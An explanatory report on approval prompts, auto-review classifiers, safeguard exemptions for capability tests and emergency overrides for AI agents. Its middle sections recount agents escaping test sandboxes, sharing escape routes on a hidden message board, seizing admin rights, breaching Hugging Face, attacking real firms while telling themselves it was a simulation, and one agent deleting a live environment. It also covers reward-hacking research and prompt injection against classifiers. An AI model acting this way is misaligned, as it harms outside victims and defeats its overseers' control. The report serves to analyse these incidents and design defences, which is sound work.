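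In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. People can also misread a request, but the user who made it knows what they meant.

Anthropic later gave the classifier the same dangerous commands it had given its 1,053 testers, and the classifier blocked 89% of them. It blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers caught only six that it allowed. Having one of these testers check commands after the classifier would therefore have added almost nothing.

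Evidence from ordinary use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and because users chose their own modes, the two groups may have been doing different work.

OpenAI's version, Auto-review, relies more on the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the agent keeps the same limits as before, but a separate agent approves exceptions in place of the user. In an illustration by Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox and need no review. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and refuses seven. The agent finds a safer way in four of those seven cases and asks the user in three, so the user gets three prompts instead of the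 720 that manual approval would have produced.

In tests on artificial cases, OpenAI's reviewer refused 90.3% of actions that went too far and 99.3% of those caused by the main kinds of prompt injection. The two companies used different tests, so their figures do not show which screener is better. The sandbox limits unreviewed actions, but it cannot contain an action that the reviewer wrongly allows outside it.

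As a rough estimate, a classifier with Anthropic's rates for real actions would stop about eight of the shop's ten harmful actions over 200 days and block about 80 harmless ones. If each blocked action went to the engineer, they would get about 88 prompts instead of 20,000, and roughly one in 11 would involve a harmful action, which would make the prompts worth reading. An engineer who read all 20,000 would still catch slightly more harmful actions than the classifier, but one who skipped more than about 8% of them would catch fewer.

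Another kind of model predicts what the user would choose. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people which personal data an assistant could share in various situations. Their model predicted the answers with 85.1% accuracy, or 94.4% when counting only its high-confidence predictions. This approach makes sense for privacy, which depends on people's preferences, but it could be dangerous for approving commands, because a model trained on the choices of someone who approves everything would learn to do the same.

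The main objection to screening is that it replaces one weak check with another. The programmer Simon Willison distrusts AI-based protection against prompt injection because it is "non-deterministic by nature", meaning that the same input can get different answers. He wants coding agents to run by default in a robust sandbox whose limits do not depend on a model's judgement. A blind spot in a popular classifier also exists everywhere people use it, and attackers can search for it, whereas a tired person misses things in only one company.

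Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled OpenAI's reviewer, and they warn that it will not reliably catch a model that hides its intentions. For people who click through prompts or use skip-all, though, screening did far better in the published tests. A sandbox and a classifier work well together, because the sandbox limits what an agent can reach while the classifier judges whether an action within reach is what the user wanted.

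### Sound design or normalization of deviance

In the December 2025 essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger argued that the AI industry was repeating the pattern Diane Vaughan had called normalization of deviance. Rehberger writes that language models do not follow instructions consistently, especially when an attacker is involved, yet companies let them take actions with serious consequences. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so the companies become less careful or drop human oversight because "it worked last time". In Rehberger's words, they confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

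The shop's arithmetic shows how easily this can happen, since most weeks without any checking would pass without incident. Willison (2025), in a post also titled *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, endorsed the essay and wondered whether anyone would care before a prompt injection caused headline-grabbing economic harm. People who know the danger can still find skip-all attractive. In a talk, *Living dangerously with Claude*, Willison argued both that programmers should always use it and that they should never use it, and the audience cheered the argument for always using it.

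Agent makers reply that fewer prompts can be a deliberate improvement. Anthropic argues that rules requiring people to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The company sells agents and gains from fewer interruptions, but its testers' poor results support the point. OpenAI's *running codex safely* describes the settings for its own staff. They turn on the automatic reviewer, so staff get fewer prompts, but they allow only restricted sandboxes, which rules out the yolo setting.

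Rehberger's criticism and this reply can both be right, because they describe different ways of removing an approval prompt. In a sound design, someone deliberately replaces the prompt with another safeguard and measures what the new one misses. People can also drift into skipping the prompt because nothing has gone wrong yet, without checking what protection they have lost.

Auto mode's launch looks mostly like design, since Anthropic announced the change and published the classifier's error rates. Anthropic's confidence about prompt injection was harder to justify. In an outside test it commissioned, none of 720 attacks succeeded against its models in auto mode. But attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time in skip-all mode, so the models were already resisting nearly all of them and the test provided little evidence about the classifier. According to Willison's *Auto mode is now the default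 in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic's staff told Willison that they had "pretty much mitigated every attack". Less than three weeks later, Willison's *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) described an attack by Rehberger, who reported that it worked 80% of the time.

The quarter of sessions that start in skip-all look more like drift, although Anthropic does not say how many ran in containers, where its advice permits the setting. In September 2026, Claude Code still asked before running commands that would delete a user's home folder, even in skip-all mode. By late November users could turn off that last prompt too, a change that is harder to classify. Anthropic says to turn it off only in an isolated environment containing nothing the user needs to keep, and Claude Code prints a notice at start-up. That is reasonable for a disposable container, but the first skip-all setting came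 with similar advice.

### Prompts worth reading

The shop could send its engineer far fewer approval prompts and still limit what the agent does on its own. If restarting the checkout service is routine and safe, the agent can do it and notify someone. For a larger repair, the agent can propose one plan that names the services and settings it will change, so the engineer can review the whole repair at once rather than respond to a dozen separate prompts.

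The software also has to keep the agent within the approved plan. In Claude Code, approving a plan ends the planning stage and selects the mode for the work that follows. If the user picks skip-all, the agent can do things outside the plan. The shop would need a separate rule that blocks changes to any other service.

Approval should be specific. A person who tells Claude Code's classifier that a blocked action is allowed has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the exact branch of code the agent will overwrite. By default, the permission covers only that action. Silence should count as a refusal. When Claude Code asks in auto or skip-all mode whether it can delete a critical folder, it normally denies the request if nobody answers the terminal prompt within two minutes, so the agent can carry on with something else. Anthropic still recommends that people review the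 agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

None of this guarantees that the engineer will keep reading, and real harmful prompts are too rare to show whether they do. The shop could use the method from Anthropic's experiment and occasionally show a dangerous-looking command that cannot run, after telling staff that such tests happen. One test every five days would give 40 in 200 days. An engineer who reads every prompt should catch about 36, and one who reads a tenth of them should catch about four.

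## Switching safeguards off for a test

A well-designed approval step gives people less reason to switch it off out of frustration. Some tests still need exemptions, though, and these usually rely on a sealed environment to make up for the missing safeguard. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, all disclosed that agents had gone beyond their tests and acted against real companies or people.

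### Why laboratories remove the filters

AI laboratories commonly promise in their published safety policies to test models in ways that do not underestimate their capabilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists this promise among the features the policies share.

A laboratory uses test results to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. If those safeguards are already on during the test, the laboratory cannot tell how much harmful capability they need to block. Filters also sometimes fail, and an attacker who gets past one can use the model's full capabilities. This is why OpenAI removed the filters for its hacking test, ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. Anthropic does the same in its own hacking tests.

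Without the filter, far more depends on the sealed environment. Suppose the filter stops 99 of every 100 dangerous attempts, and the environment contains 99 of every 100 that reach it. If a laboratory's agents made 10,000 attempts, turning off the filter would raise the number of escapes from about one to about 100. These figures are invented, and they probably overstate how well the sealed environment works, because an agent that finds a gap can use it again or tell other agents about it.

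The July tests at OpenAI lacked the filter and other safeguards. The last column of this table gives an inference about each safeguard, because OpenAI has not published such an assessment.

| Safeguard | What it does | In the July tests | Would it distort the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on hacking requests | blocks dangerous requests and answers | off | yes, it would block much of the test |
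| Production instructions | tell the agent to stay within its task | lighter, generic instructions | probably not much |
| Automatic reviewer | checks risky actions before the agent takes them | off | only if it blocked steps the task needs |
| Reasoning monitor | reads the model's written reasoning and alerts staff | not running | no, if it only sends alerts |
| Sealed environment | keeps the agent off the internet | on | no |

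The filter was the only safeguard that clearly had to be switched off for these tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company already ran reasoning monitors on many of its training runs and on most of its staff's coding agents, but not on these tests. Nobody had switched a monitor off, so an inventory of overrides would not have found the gap. Testers have to compare the test with the live product and list every missing safeguard, whatever the reason for its absence.

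### How OpenAI's test reached Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for answers to their test. OpenAI staff had seen parts of the problem during the several weeks before the break-in. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, lets readers compare what staff knew with what they decided.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
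|---|---|---|
| Late May | an agent exchanging messages with others, and forbidden internet access | the leaders who handled the July outage did not learn of its significance |
| 27 June | an alert about unusual network activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym | on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | an outage, and signs that someone had taken control of a shared service | took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and began repairs |
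| 7 July | a rebuilt service with the known weaknesses closed | restarted the hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | no sign of the intrusion into Hugging Face | the tests continued |
| 19 July | an alert about unusual use of credentials | investigated and began stopping the tests |

Agents in the sealed environment could not reach the internet directly, but some needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal store of software packages. The store could go online to fetch packages. Many agents shared one set of credentials for the store.

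During training in May, agents began leaving notes for each other in the store. OpenAI had unintentionally given some of them tasks that depended on files they could not get. The notes grew into a message board where agents working on separate tasks traded information, including ways to get online. An internal team noticed some of this in late May.

The responders on 27 June could see that agents in the hacking test were using the store as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff thought the run could continue. One plausible reason is that they took an alarm about hacking as a sign that the hacking test was working. The alert would have seemed much more serious if it had come from an agent assigned to fill in spreadsheets.

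By 5 July the agents had overloaded the store, and responders found evidence that someone had gained administrator rights over it. They fixed the weaknesses they knew about, and rebuilding the store incidentally erased the message board. But the leaders did not understand how much the agents had been communicating, and the repairs did not address the agents' persistent search for a way out of the store.

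The hacking tests restarted on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July. Later that day they started a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's live servers and downloaded four private collections of its code.

Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked the company whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI's alert on 19 July concerned activity inside its own network, and its investigators did not connect that activity to the break-in until 20 July. OpenAI publicly disclosed its part in the break-in on 21 July.

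OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its summary, also published in August, it wrote "should have". "Should have" seems right for 27 June, when responders had already traced the activity to a particular test and could have stopped it. It may be a little harsh on the team that saw odd behaviour in May, since OpenAI's account doesn't show that they had clear instructions about whom to tell.

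### What the missing safeguards might have prevented

After the incident, OpenAI measured how often agents attack the infrastructure around them during ExploitGym. It compared its lightweight test set-up with the instructions and surrounding software that its products use. The production set-up could reduce the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

That is a large effect, and the safeguard probably did not need to be removed. Instructions to stay within bounds should not make an agent worse at finding a flaw in the program it is supposed to attack. But OpenAI has not reported whether the production set-up also lowered the agents' scores, which testers need to know before deciding to keep that set-up. The company also calls the experiments preliminary and writes only that the tendency "can" drop this far.

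Even a hundredfold reduction leaves some risk when there are thousands of runs. If one run in 100 attacked the infrastructure, 10,000 runs would produce 100 attacks, and the production set-up would cut that to one. In July, a single attack might have been enough, because an agent that found a way out could post it on the message board for the other agents.

OpenAI also tested two safeguards on records of the incident. The automatic reviewer from its coding agent would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked. OpenAI's reasoning monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

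While investigating the incident, OpenAI improved the monitors' ability to catch the kinds of behaviour involved, then tested them on the same incident. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds. Monitors built without that hindsight might have raised the alarm later or missed some of the activity, and the improved ones may do less well on a different kind of incident.

An earlier page to the security team in July would also have helped only if the person who received it had been ready to stop the run. Monitoring tools alerted OpenAI's staff on 27 June and again on 5 July, and the tests either continued or soon restarted.

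### Open connections at Anthropic, Meta and the AI Security Institute

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests for cases where a model had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs. In six of them, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The six runs made up three incidents, the earliest in April, each involving a different model.

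All three happened in or around test environments from an outside partner, Irregular. Anthropic and Irregular both believed the environments had no internet connection, and Claude was told so in its instructions. A misunderstanding between the companies had left the connection open. The models were running without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic normally uses to prevent misuse.

The most serious incident spanned four of the six runs. The invented company that Claude was supposed to attack had the same name as a real website. Claude attacked the real company and reached several hundred rows of its data. In another run, Claude published harmful software where anyone could download it, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. In the last run, Claude could not reach its invented target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application.

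None of the three victim organisations reported an intrusion, and the two that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed one. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped its hacking tests the same day and had identified all three incidents by 24 July.

Spot checks are a poor way to find six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests, but for most it reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. A reviewer who picked 1% of the runs at random would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and picking 10% would have raised that chance to only 47%. An automatic monitor can read every run, so it is much better suited to finding such rare events, provided it recognises them.

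Meta's case resembles Anthropic's. In early August, Meta disclosed that a model in development had accessed the internet and hacked another organisation's system because an independent testing company had misconfigured something, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, a news article that Rep. Lieu's office (2026) reposted.

Testers at the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that in a small number of runs, agents used this access to take "sustained action against real people" beyond their task. A Constellation Research headline said the institute had found 19 instances of attempted attacks by Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The exemption removed the agents' isolation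 from the internet as well as the filter, so the tests needed another safeguard to compensate, such as a monitor that could stop an agent that left its task.

### Faulty set-ups and misaligned models

The companies had to decide whether the incidents happened because of the test set-up or because the models were misaligned, meaning that they acted against what their developers or users intended. Closing the connections should prevent such incidents if the set-up caused them, but misaligned models may look for another way out or do harm even where the set-up contains no mistakes.

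In July, Anthropic considered its three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and task. This view is fairly well supported. Anthropic had told Claude it had no internet access and had asked it to break into a target. Realistic details are normal in such tests, so a realistic target did not prove Claude had left the exercise. Nobody had told Claude which systems were off limits.

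Claude sometimes worked out that the systems were real. In all four runs of the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised this but never stopped because of it. Mythos 5 considered that publishing its harmful software would be a real attack, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in. All three models had internet access that they should not have had. Anthropic warns against reading much into the differences between them, since the tasks were different and there were only three incidents.

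By the end of August, Anthropic had changed its account. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. One was motivated reasoning, meaning that the models may have interpreted evidence so that they could keep believing in the simulation. The other was a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Part of the change may come from the addition of the AI Security Institute's incident, in which internet access was intentional. Anthropic called its findings preliminary and was still investigating how much the models had understood.

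Anthropic also investigated where such behaviour might come from by training a model on 80 real training tasks that it knew a model could cheat on. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved nearly as badly. This is good evidence that rewarding a model for cheating can make it reckless. It does not establish that cheating caused the three incidents, because the experiment concentrated on flawed tasks that normally make up a small part of training.

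OpenAI's case is harder to blame on a faulty set-up, because its agents broke through an existing barrier. OpenAI calls their behaviour misaligned. Some agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, but continued. Others found the message board and refused to take part. Yet OpenAI's staff had given agents shared credentials, restarted the tests too soon and left out a monitor that they could have kept.

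Both explanations are probably right for most of these incidents, but testers can act on only one of them when they plan a test. They do not yet know how the model will behave, and a mistake in the set-up does more damage if the model is misaligned, so they should plan as though it will use any opening it finds.

### Preparing a test exemption

The online shop may want to know whether its maintenance agent could repair the checkout on its own. To find out, the shop has to switch off the approval step. The procedure in the table draws on the practices Anthropic now asks its outside testers to follow and on the failures at OpenAI. The right-hand column applies it to the shop, which runs the test on a copy of its systems.

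| Step | At the shop |
|---|---|
| 1. Name each safeguard that the test removes, the reason, and who authorised it | the approval step, on the copy only, because waiting for approval would hide what the agent can do alone; authorised by the head of operations |
| 2. Keep every monitor that does not alter the result | the activity log and the alarm on unusual commands stay on |
| 3. Verify the seal before every run | a script tries to reach the live shop and the payment provider from the copy, and the run starts only if every attempt fails |
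| 4. Check that the task is solvable | an engineer has already repaired the same fault on the copy |
| 5. Give the agent its limits as instructions | "Work only on the copy. Do not contact any other system." |
| 6. Name who must stop the run, and when | the engineer on call, after 30 minutes with an alarm that they cannot show to be false |
| 7. Name who may restart it | the head of operations, after reading a written explanation of what happened |

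Step 1 is the least developed at the laboratories. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic names the person who authorised the reduced safeguards in its published accounts. OpenAI plans to clarify who decides on pausing a run, isolating systems, notifying other organisations and approving a restart, but its list doesn't include the decision to remove safeguards. A named person should be responsible for that decision, because it determines how much the test relies on its other protections.

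Anthropic is building controls to stop its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection than the company now requires. If anyone can start an agent without its normal safeguards, some people will do so without realising they need an exemption.

A monitor complicates the second step if it does more than watch, because it can then affect the result. Anthropic's new monitor for its internal tests looks for attempts to escape and for unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. An agent stopped by mistake would get a lower score than it deserved, so testers should count such runs separately. In training, a model may also learn to avoid whatever the monitor catches, so Anthropic modified the version it uses there to avoid encouraging this.

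Verifying that a test environment is sealed takes two checks. The first is whether the environment is closed as intended. A script can check this in seconds before each run, and doing so would very likely have caught the open connection at Anthropic's partner. The second is whether a capable agent could open the environment. OpenAI had tested its environment before the incident, but its agents combined flaws that nobody knew about.

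For the second check, Anthropic asks testers to have the model look for weaknesses in its own environment. The model first studies the configuration, then tries to escape under close supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. This should happen without internet access and ideally inside a second sealed environment, since the first may fail. A short attempt is not enough, because a test can involve thousands of runs. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described similar work in which the company's strongest models looked for ways out of its hardened environments.

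These checks are only as reliable as the model that carries them out. A model that would cheat to pass its later tests might not report everything it finds. No published incident shows a model doing this, but the possibility is a reason to use several models and to keep the simple script as well. The script should also run every time, because a change to some other system can open a connection after a thorough check has found none.

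Impossible tasks were a major factor in OpenAI's incident. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could not succeed by the intended method kept going and tried riskier ones.

Testers should not delete a task just because no model has solved it, since a stronger model may be the first to do so, and a capability test has to detect that progress. A better check is whether somebody can demonstrate a solution, or at least show that the target is running and the necessary files are there. OpenAI is also training its models to report a broken task or stop safely, which would help when a broken task gets past this check.

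The wording in step 5 comes from Anthropic's incidents. Its testers had told Claude, in effect, "You do not have internet access", which was false and gave Claude a reason to treat the real internet as part of the simulation. Anthropic now recommends an instruction such as "You should not access the internet", which still applies if someone has left a connection open. The agent can ignore an instruction, so the seal is still necessary.

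All this makes testing slower and more expensive. OpenAI acknowledged that its new security standards were very costly and delayed its research. A poorly sealed test can also waste money, because its results may be worthless. ExploitGym was supposed to measure whether agents could exploit a flaw themselves, but many found the answers by cheating. Some then kept attacking Hugging Face, which gained them nothing, because they misunderstood how OpenAI would grade them.

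### Stopping and restarting a run

The responders on 27 June could let the run continue unless they saw a good reason to stop it. In August, OpenAI reversed this default for its most severe alerts. Safety, security and research staff now have 30 minutes after OpenAI pages them to establish that the alert is a false positive. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. If this rule had applied in June and the alert had counted as severe, the run would have stopped, because the responders knew that the activity was real.

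A response within half an hour would also have been soon enough to limit the July intrusion, because the agents took just under 13 hours to get from running commands on one Hugging Face server to administrator access across several groups of servers. Limiting a faster attack would require an automatic stop.

The rule depends on people being honest about which alarms are false positives. Anthropic found that its reviewers sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, which left the tasks in use longer than they should have been. Someone who has to halt an expensive run in the middle of the night may also be tempted to accept an innocent explanation. At the shop, the engineer should have to write down the evidence that an alarm is false, so somebody else can check it the next day.

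OpenAI's new arrangements failed within weeks. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access sent queries to a public chatbot (Kahn, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, 2026). Monitoring flagged the breach in 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown did not work, and the run continued for another two and a half hours (Forkast, *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet*, 2026). OpenAI's targets allow 30 minutes to notify staff and another 30 for them to decide. If the alert was one of the most severe, the run should have stopped within about an hour of the flag.

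OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, as it explained in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. This was its second pause in three months. After the July incident, it had stopped some training for two weeks, and Fortune (2026) reported in August that its largest planned training runs were still on hold.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that the company has since built for stopping models. It halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to pause or stop a job. The system does not help if people are slow to notice a problem or decide what to do. The September delay lasted hours, and 35 seconds would have been a tiny part of it.

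Two other changes matter more for a case like that one. If Control Room itself breaks down, it stops the models' output, so a failure in the stopping system should no longer let a run continue. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI also now stops a training job automatically when monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, so nobody has to spend 30 minutes deciding what to do about such a clear breach.

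An automatic stop suits a laboratory, where it usually wastes only some computing time. On a live system, it can leave a repair half finished. The shop can use the automatic stop freely on the copy, but before doing so on the real checkout, the shop would have to make sure the agent's changes are safe to interrupt.

Restarting a test needs stricter approval than stopping one. Anyone on call should be able to stop a test without asking permission, because an unnecessary stop usually does less harm than an intrusion. The decision to restart can wait for someone who is not under pressure to finish the test. In August, OpenAI promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, but it did not publish their names or positions.

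OpenAI restarted on 7 July after repairing the weaknesses it knew about. In September it set a stricter condition, that it would resume only after confirming it had closed the gap and after further attempts to break the system. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published that month, argues for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run of this kind continues. The AI Security Institute published its own conditions in August, before it had met them: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designs its tests. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October.

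Announcing the conditions in advance makes it harder to relax them when a deadline approaches. A laboratory can also restart in stages. Anthropic resumed most of its training but kept some high-risk tasks on hold until people could review them, and OpenAI went through its research jobs one by one.

Whoever approves a restart also needs to know about earlier warnings. OpenAI's leaders didn't understand what colleagues had seen in May when they dealt with the July outage, and the repair erased the message board where they might have found out. Before the shop's head of operations lets a test resume, the engineer should save the agent's records, collect every earlier alarm from the same test, and explain how the agent got out.

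## Authorising an emergency override

Testers can plan an exemption days in advance and postpone the test if something is missing, but people have to act quickly in an emergency. An organisation therefore needs to decide beforehand who may suspend which safeguards, and how. Facebook's outage on 4 October 2021 is a good argument for deciding early, because the company's protections against intruders also slowed down its own engineers.

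In an engineering account the next day, Facebook (2021) traced the outage to routine maintenance. A command meant to check the network's capacity instead cut all the connections between the company's data centres. An auditing tool should have blocked the command, but it had a bug. The company's DNS servers tell the rest of the internet where to find its sites. When they could no longer reach the data centres, they automatically became unreachable too.

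Engineers could not connect to the data centres over the normal network or the separate backup network, and the loss of DNS had broken many of the tools they would have used to investigate. The company had to send people there. The buildings are hard to enter and the equipment is hard to modify even on site, so the engineers lost more time activating the procedures that gave them access.

The account concludes that the protections were still worth having, since they improve security every day and slow down recovery only in a rare event. That seems right. Facebook had a backup network, but it was down too, so the outage is a better argument for an emergency route that does not depend on whatever has failed than for weaker protections.

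The internet company Cloudflare had a similar problem more recently. InfoQ (2026) reported that circular dependencies had slowed Cloudflare's response to past outages, because people needed the broken system to repair it. After two global outages in late 2025, Cloudflare paused other work to make its network more resilient. This included changing its break-glass procedures and removing the circular dependencies, and Cloudflare has since reported finishing the work.

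### What counts as an emergency

Microsoft reserves its emergency accounts for situations where nobody can use the normal administrator accounts. Google allows overrides in a wider range of situations. Its servers normally block software that nobody has reviewed, but a developer can set an emergency flag to bypass this check during an outage or when the check itself has failed. Google still describes the flag as a last resort.

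Under pressure, people can waste time debating whether a problem is serious enough to justify emergency action. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks* therefore recommends writing down numerical triggers, such as an agent's error rate staying above 50% for 15 minutes. AWS uses "break-glass" to mean people taking over a failed agent's work by hand, but numerical triggers would work just as well for overrides.

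Before any override, people can also consider making the repair themselves. If the engineer at the online shop knows which service to restart, they can restart it and leave the agent's safeguards on. An override makes sense only if the agent can make a repair that people could not make quickly enough.

The shop could define an emergency as a situation in which more than 20% of payments have been failing for ten minutes, the approval step is delaying a repair, and doing the repair by hand would take too long. A late release would not qualify. Since fixed triggers will miss some emergencies nobody foresaw, the head of operations could also declare one and write down the reason.

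The agent should not be able to change the measurements that trigger an emergency override. If it also maintains the payment monitor, one bad change to the monitor could produce a false emergency and give the agent more freedom.

### Safeguards that stay on

A break-glass override can bypass every check, but Barrett and colleagues warn that such broad access leaves more room for human error. Google's emergency flag is narrower. It lets unreviewed software run, which removes a safeguard against mistakes, but it keeps the safeguards that help people notice them. Google still saves a snapshot of the code, notifies its central security team and the team that owns the service, and checks at least once a day for software that got in this way and is still running.

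The shop could apply the same idea to its maintenance agent:

| Safeguard | During an emergency | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for changes to the broken service | may go off | it is delaying the repair |
| Approval for changes to other services | stays on | the repair does not need them |
| Ban on deleting live data and backups | always on | nobody could undo a mistake |
| Activity log and alarms | always on | people need to know what the agent is doing |
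| Stop button | always on | the repair may go wrong |
| Rules on who may grant an override | always on | otherwise one override could be used to grant another |

The shop can keep its ban on deleting live data in every emergency, because the ban limits only the agent. If deleting live data is the only way to end an outage, for example because a faulty program has filled every disk, a person can do it by hand under the rules that apply to staff. If the activity log has failed, the agent should get no extra freedom, and the engineers should make the repair themselves.

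Software can enforce such a list. *Sovereign Execution Broker* describes a design in which a person signs an emergency request, and the software carries it out only if a separate emergency policy allows the requested change.

### Who may act

Barrett and colleagues would restrict break-glass access to the engineers responsible for keeping a service running. For one kind of override, Google also requires those engineers to be in a "panic room", a place with extra physical security. AWS, however, warns against emergency procedures that only one or two people know how to carry out.

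Each person added to the list could misuse or lose the credentials, but a very short list may leave nobody available. Suppose the shop can reach any given engineer within five minutes on 80% of nights. It would then reach nobody in that time on 20% of nights with one name on the list, 4% with two and 0.8% with three. This assumes that the engineers are unavailable for unrelated reasons, but a failed phone network could make all three unreachable at once.

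The people on the list can share an emergency account or have one each. Microsoft normally recommends at least two shared accounts, with the credentials kept in secure places that several administrators can reach. It also allows individual accounts, which make it clearer who did what and can be used remotely. Individual accounts would suit the shop better, because an engineer woken at home at 3 a.m. cannot easily get to a safe in the office. The shop could keep the credentials for one shared account in the safe as a reserve. Microsoft also recommends reviewing the list of authorised people at least every 90 days and whenever the IT staff changes.

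### Keeping emergency credentials away from the agent

The agent should never be on the list. *Sovereign Execution Broker* gives a reason. In its design, agents show their certificates to a program called the broker, which alone holds the credentials for changing live systems. The broker checks, among other things, that the certificate is genuine, unexpired and unused, that it matches the request, and that the live system has not changed too much since the approval.

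The paper sketches a proof that an agent cannot change a live system without passing these checks. The first step is to show that an agent cannot bypass the broker, because the live system accepts changes only from the broker and the agent has no credentials of its own. An agent with an emergency credential could bypass it, so the proof assumes that emergency accounts are separate from the agents and share no credentials with them.

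The theorem does not cover what people do with those accounts. It does not guarantee that an emergency change is safe or that the person making it is honest, and the paper lists malicious emergency overrides by administrators among the things the theorem does not rule out. The paper's tests did not include emergency overrides either. They simulated nine other kinds of attack or fault, with 1,000 cases of each, and the broker rejected every improper request.

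The emergency procedure also seems to need a working broker, because the broker checks the person's signature and carries out the change. If the broker were down, the company would need another way to do both.

An agent without emergency credentials can still ask somebody who has them to authorise an override. The theorem doesn't protect against this, because the person's signature would be genuine. People are also not very good at refusing. Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a plainly dangerous command, and an engineer has more reason to approve during an outage.

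For this reason the agent should not be able to request an override. It can still report that payments are failing and that its next step is waiting for approval. A person, or an alarm that the agent does not control, should decide whether there is an emergency. This may delay the response by a few minutes when the agent is the first to understand the problem.

### One person or two

Requiring a second person's approval can catch mistakes and discourage misuse. An attacker who has taken over one engineer's account would also need to deceive a second person or take over their account. Barrett and colleagues recommend requiring a second approval for risky actions but warn that social pressure can make it worthless, because an engineer may not feel able to refuse a manager or a colleague standing over their desk. They suggest letting the approver refer the decision to a security team afterwards,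 or having someone independent check some or all of the approvals.

As with ordinary approval prompts, the approver also needs a specific request to judge.

The AWS outage of December 2025 shows how much can depend on one engineer's permissions. According to The Standard, the Financial Times reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make some changes, and that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". This interrupted a system that customers used for 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that Amazon's AI tools reportedly had the same permissions as human operators, and that nobody else had to review the changes.

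Amazon blames the misconfigured role and replied that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. The interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and no customers contacted the company about it. The two sides also disagree about a second outage. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but The Decoder reports that Amazon also said the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements could be true if the second incident was internal.

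Whichever account of the cause is right, no second person had to review the engineer's access. The peer review that Amazon introduced afterwards might have prevented the outage if the reviewer had noticed how broad the role was. A reviewer who only confirmed that the engineer needed access would not have known that the agent was about to delete anything.

After several outages in March 2026, Amazon's retail business took a similar step, requiring engineers to get two reviews before releasing a change. The requirement applied to 335 critical systems during a 90-day "code safety reset", according to NDTV, which cited a report on internal documents. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) linked one of the outages to inaccurate advice that an AI agent had taken from an old wiki, though Amazon disputes AI's role in the outages.

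Whether more approval makes systems more stable seems to depend on who gives it. The best-known evidence comes from DORA, a research programme on software delivery that is now part of Google. *Accelerate* (2018), by Forsgren, Humble and Kim, draws on more than 23,000 survey responses from four years, though not every question was asked every year. Respondents described how their teams approved changes and how well the teams delivered software.

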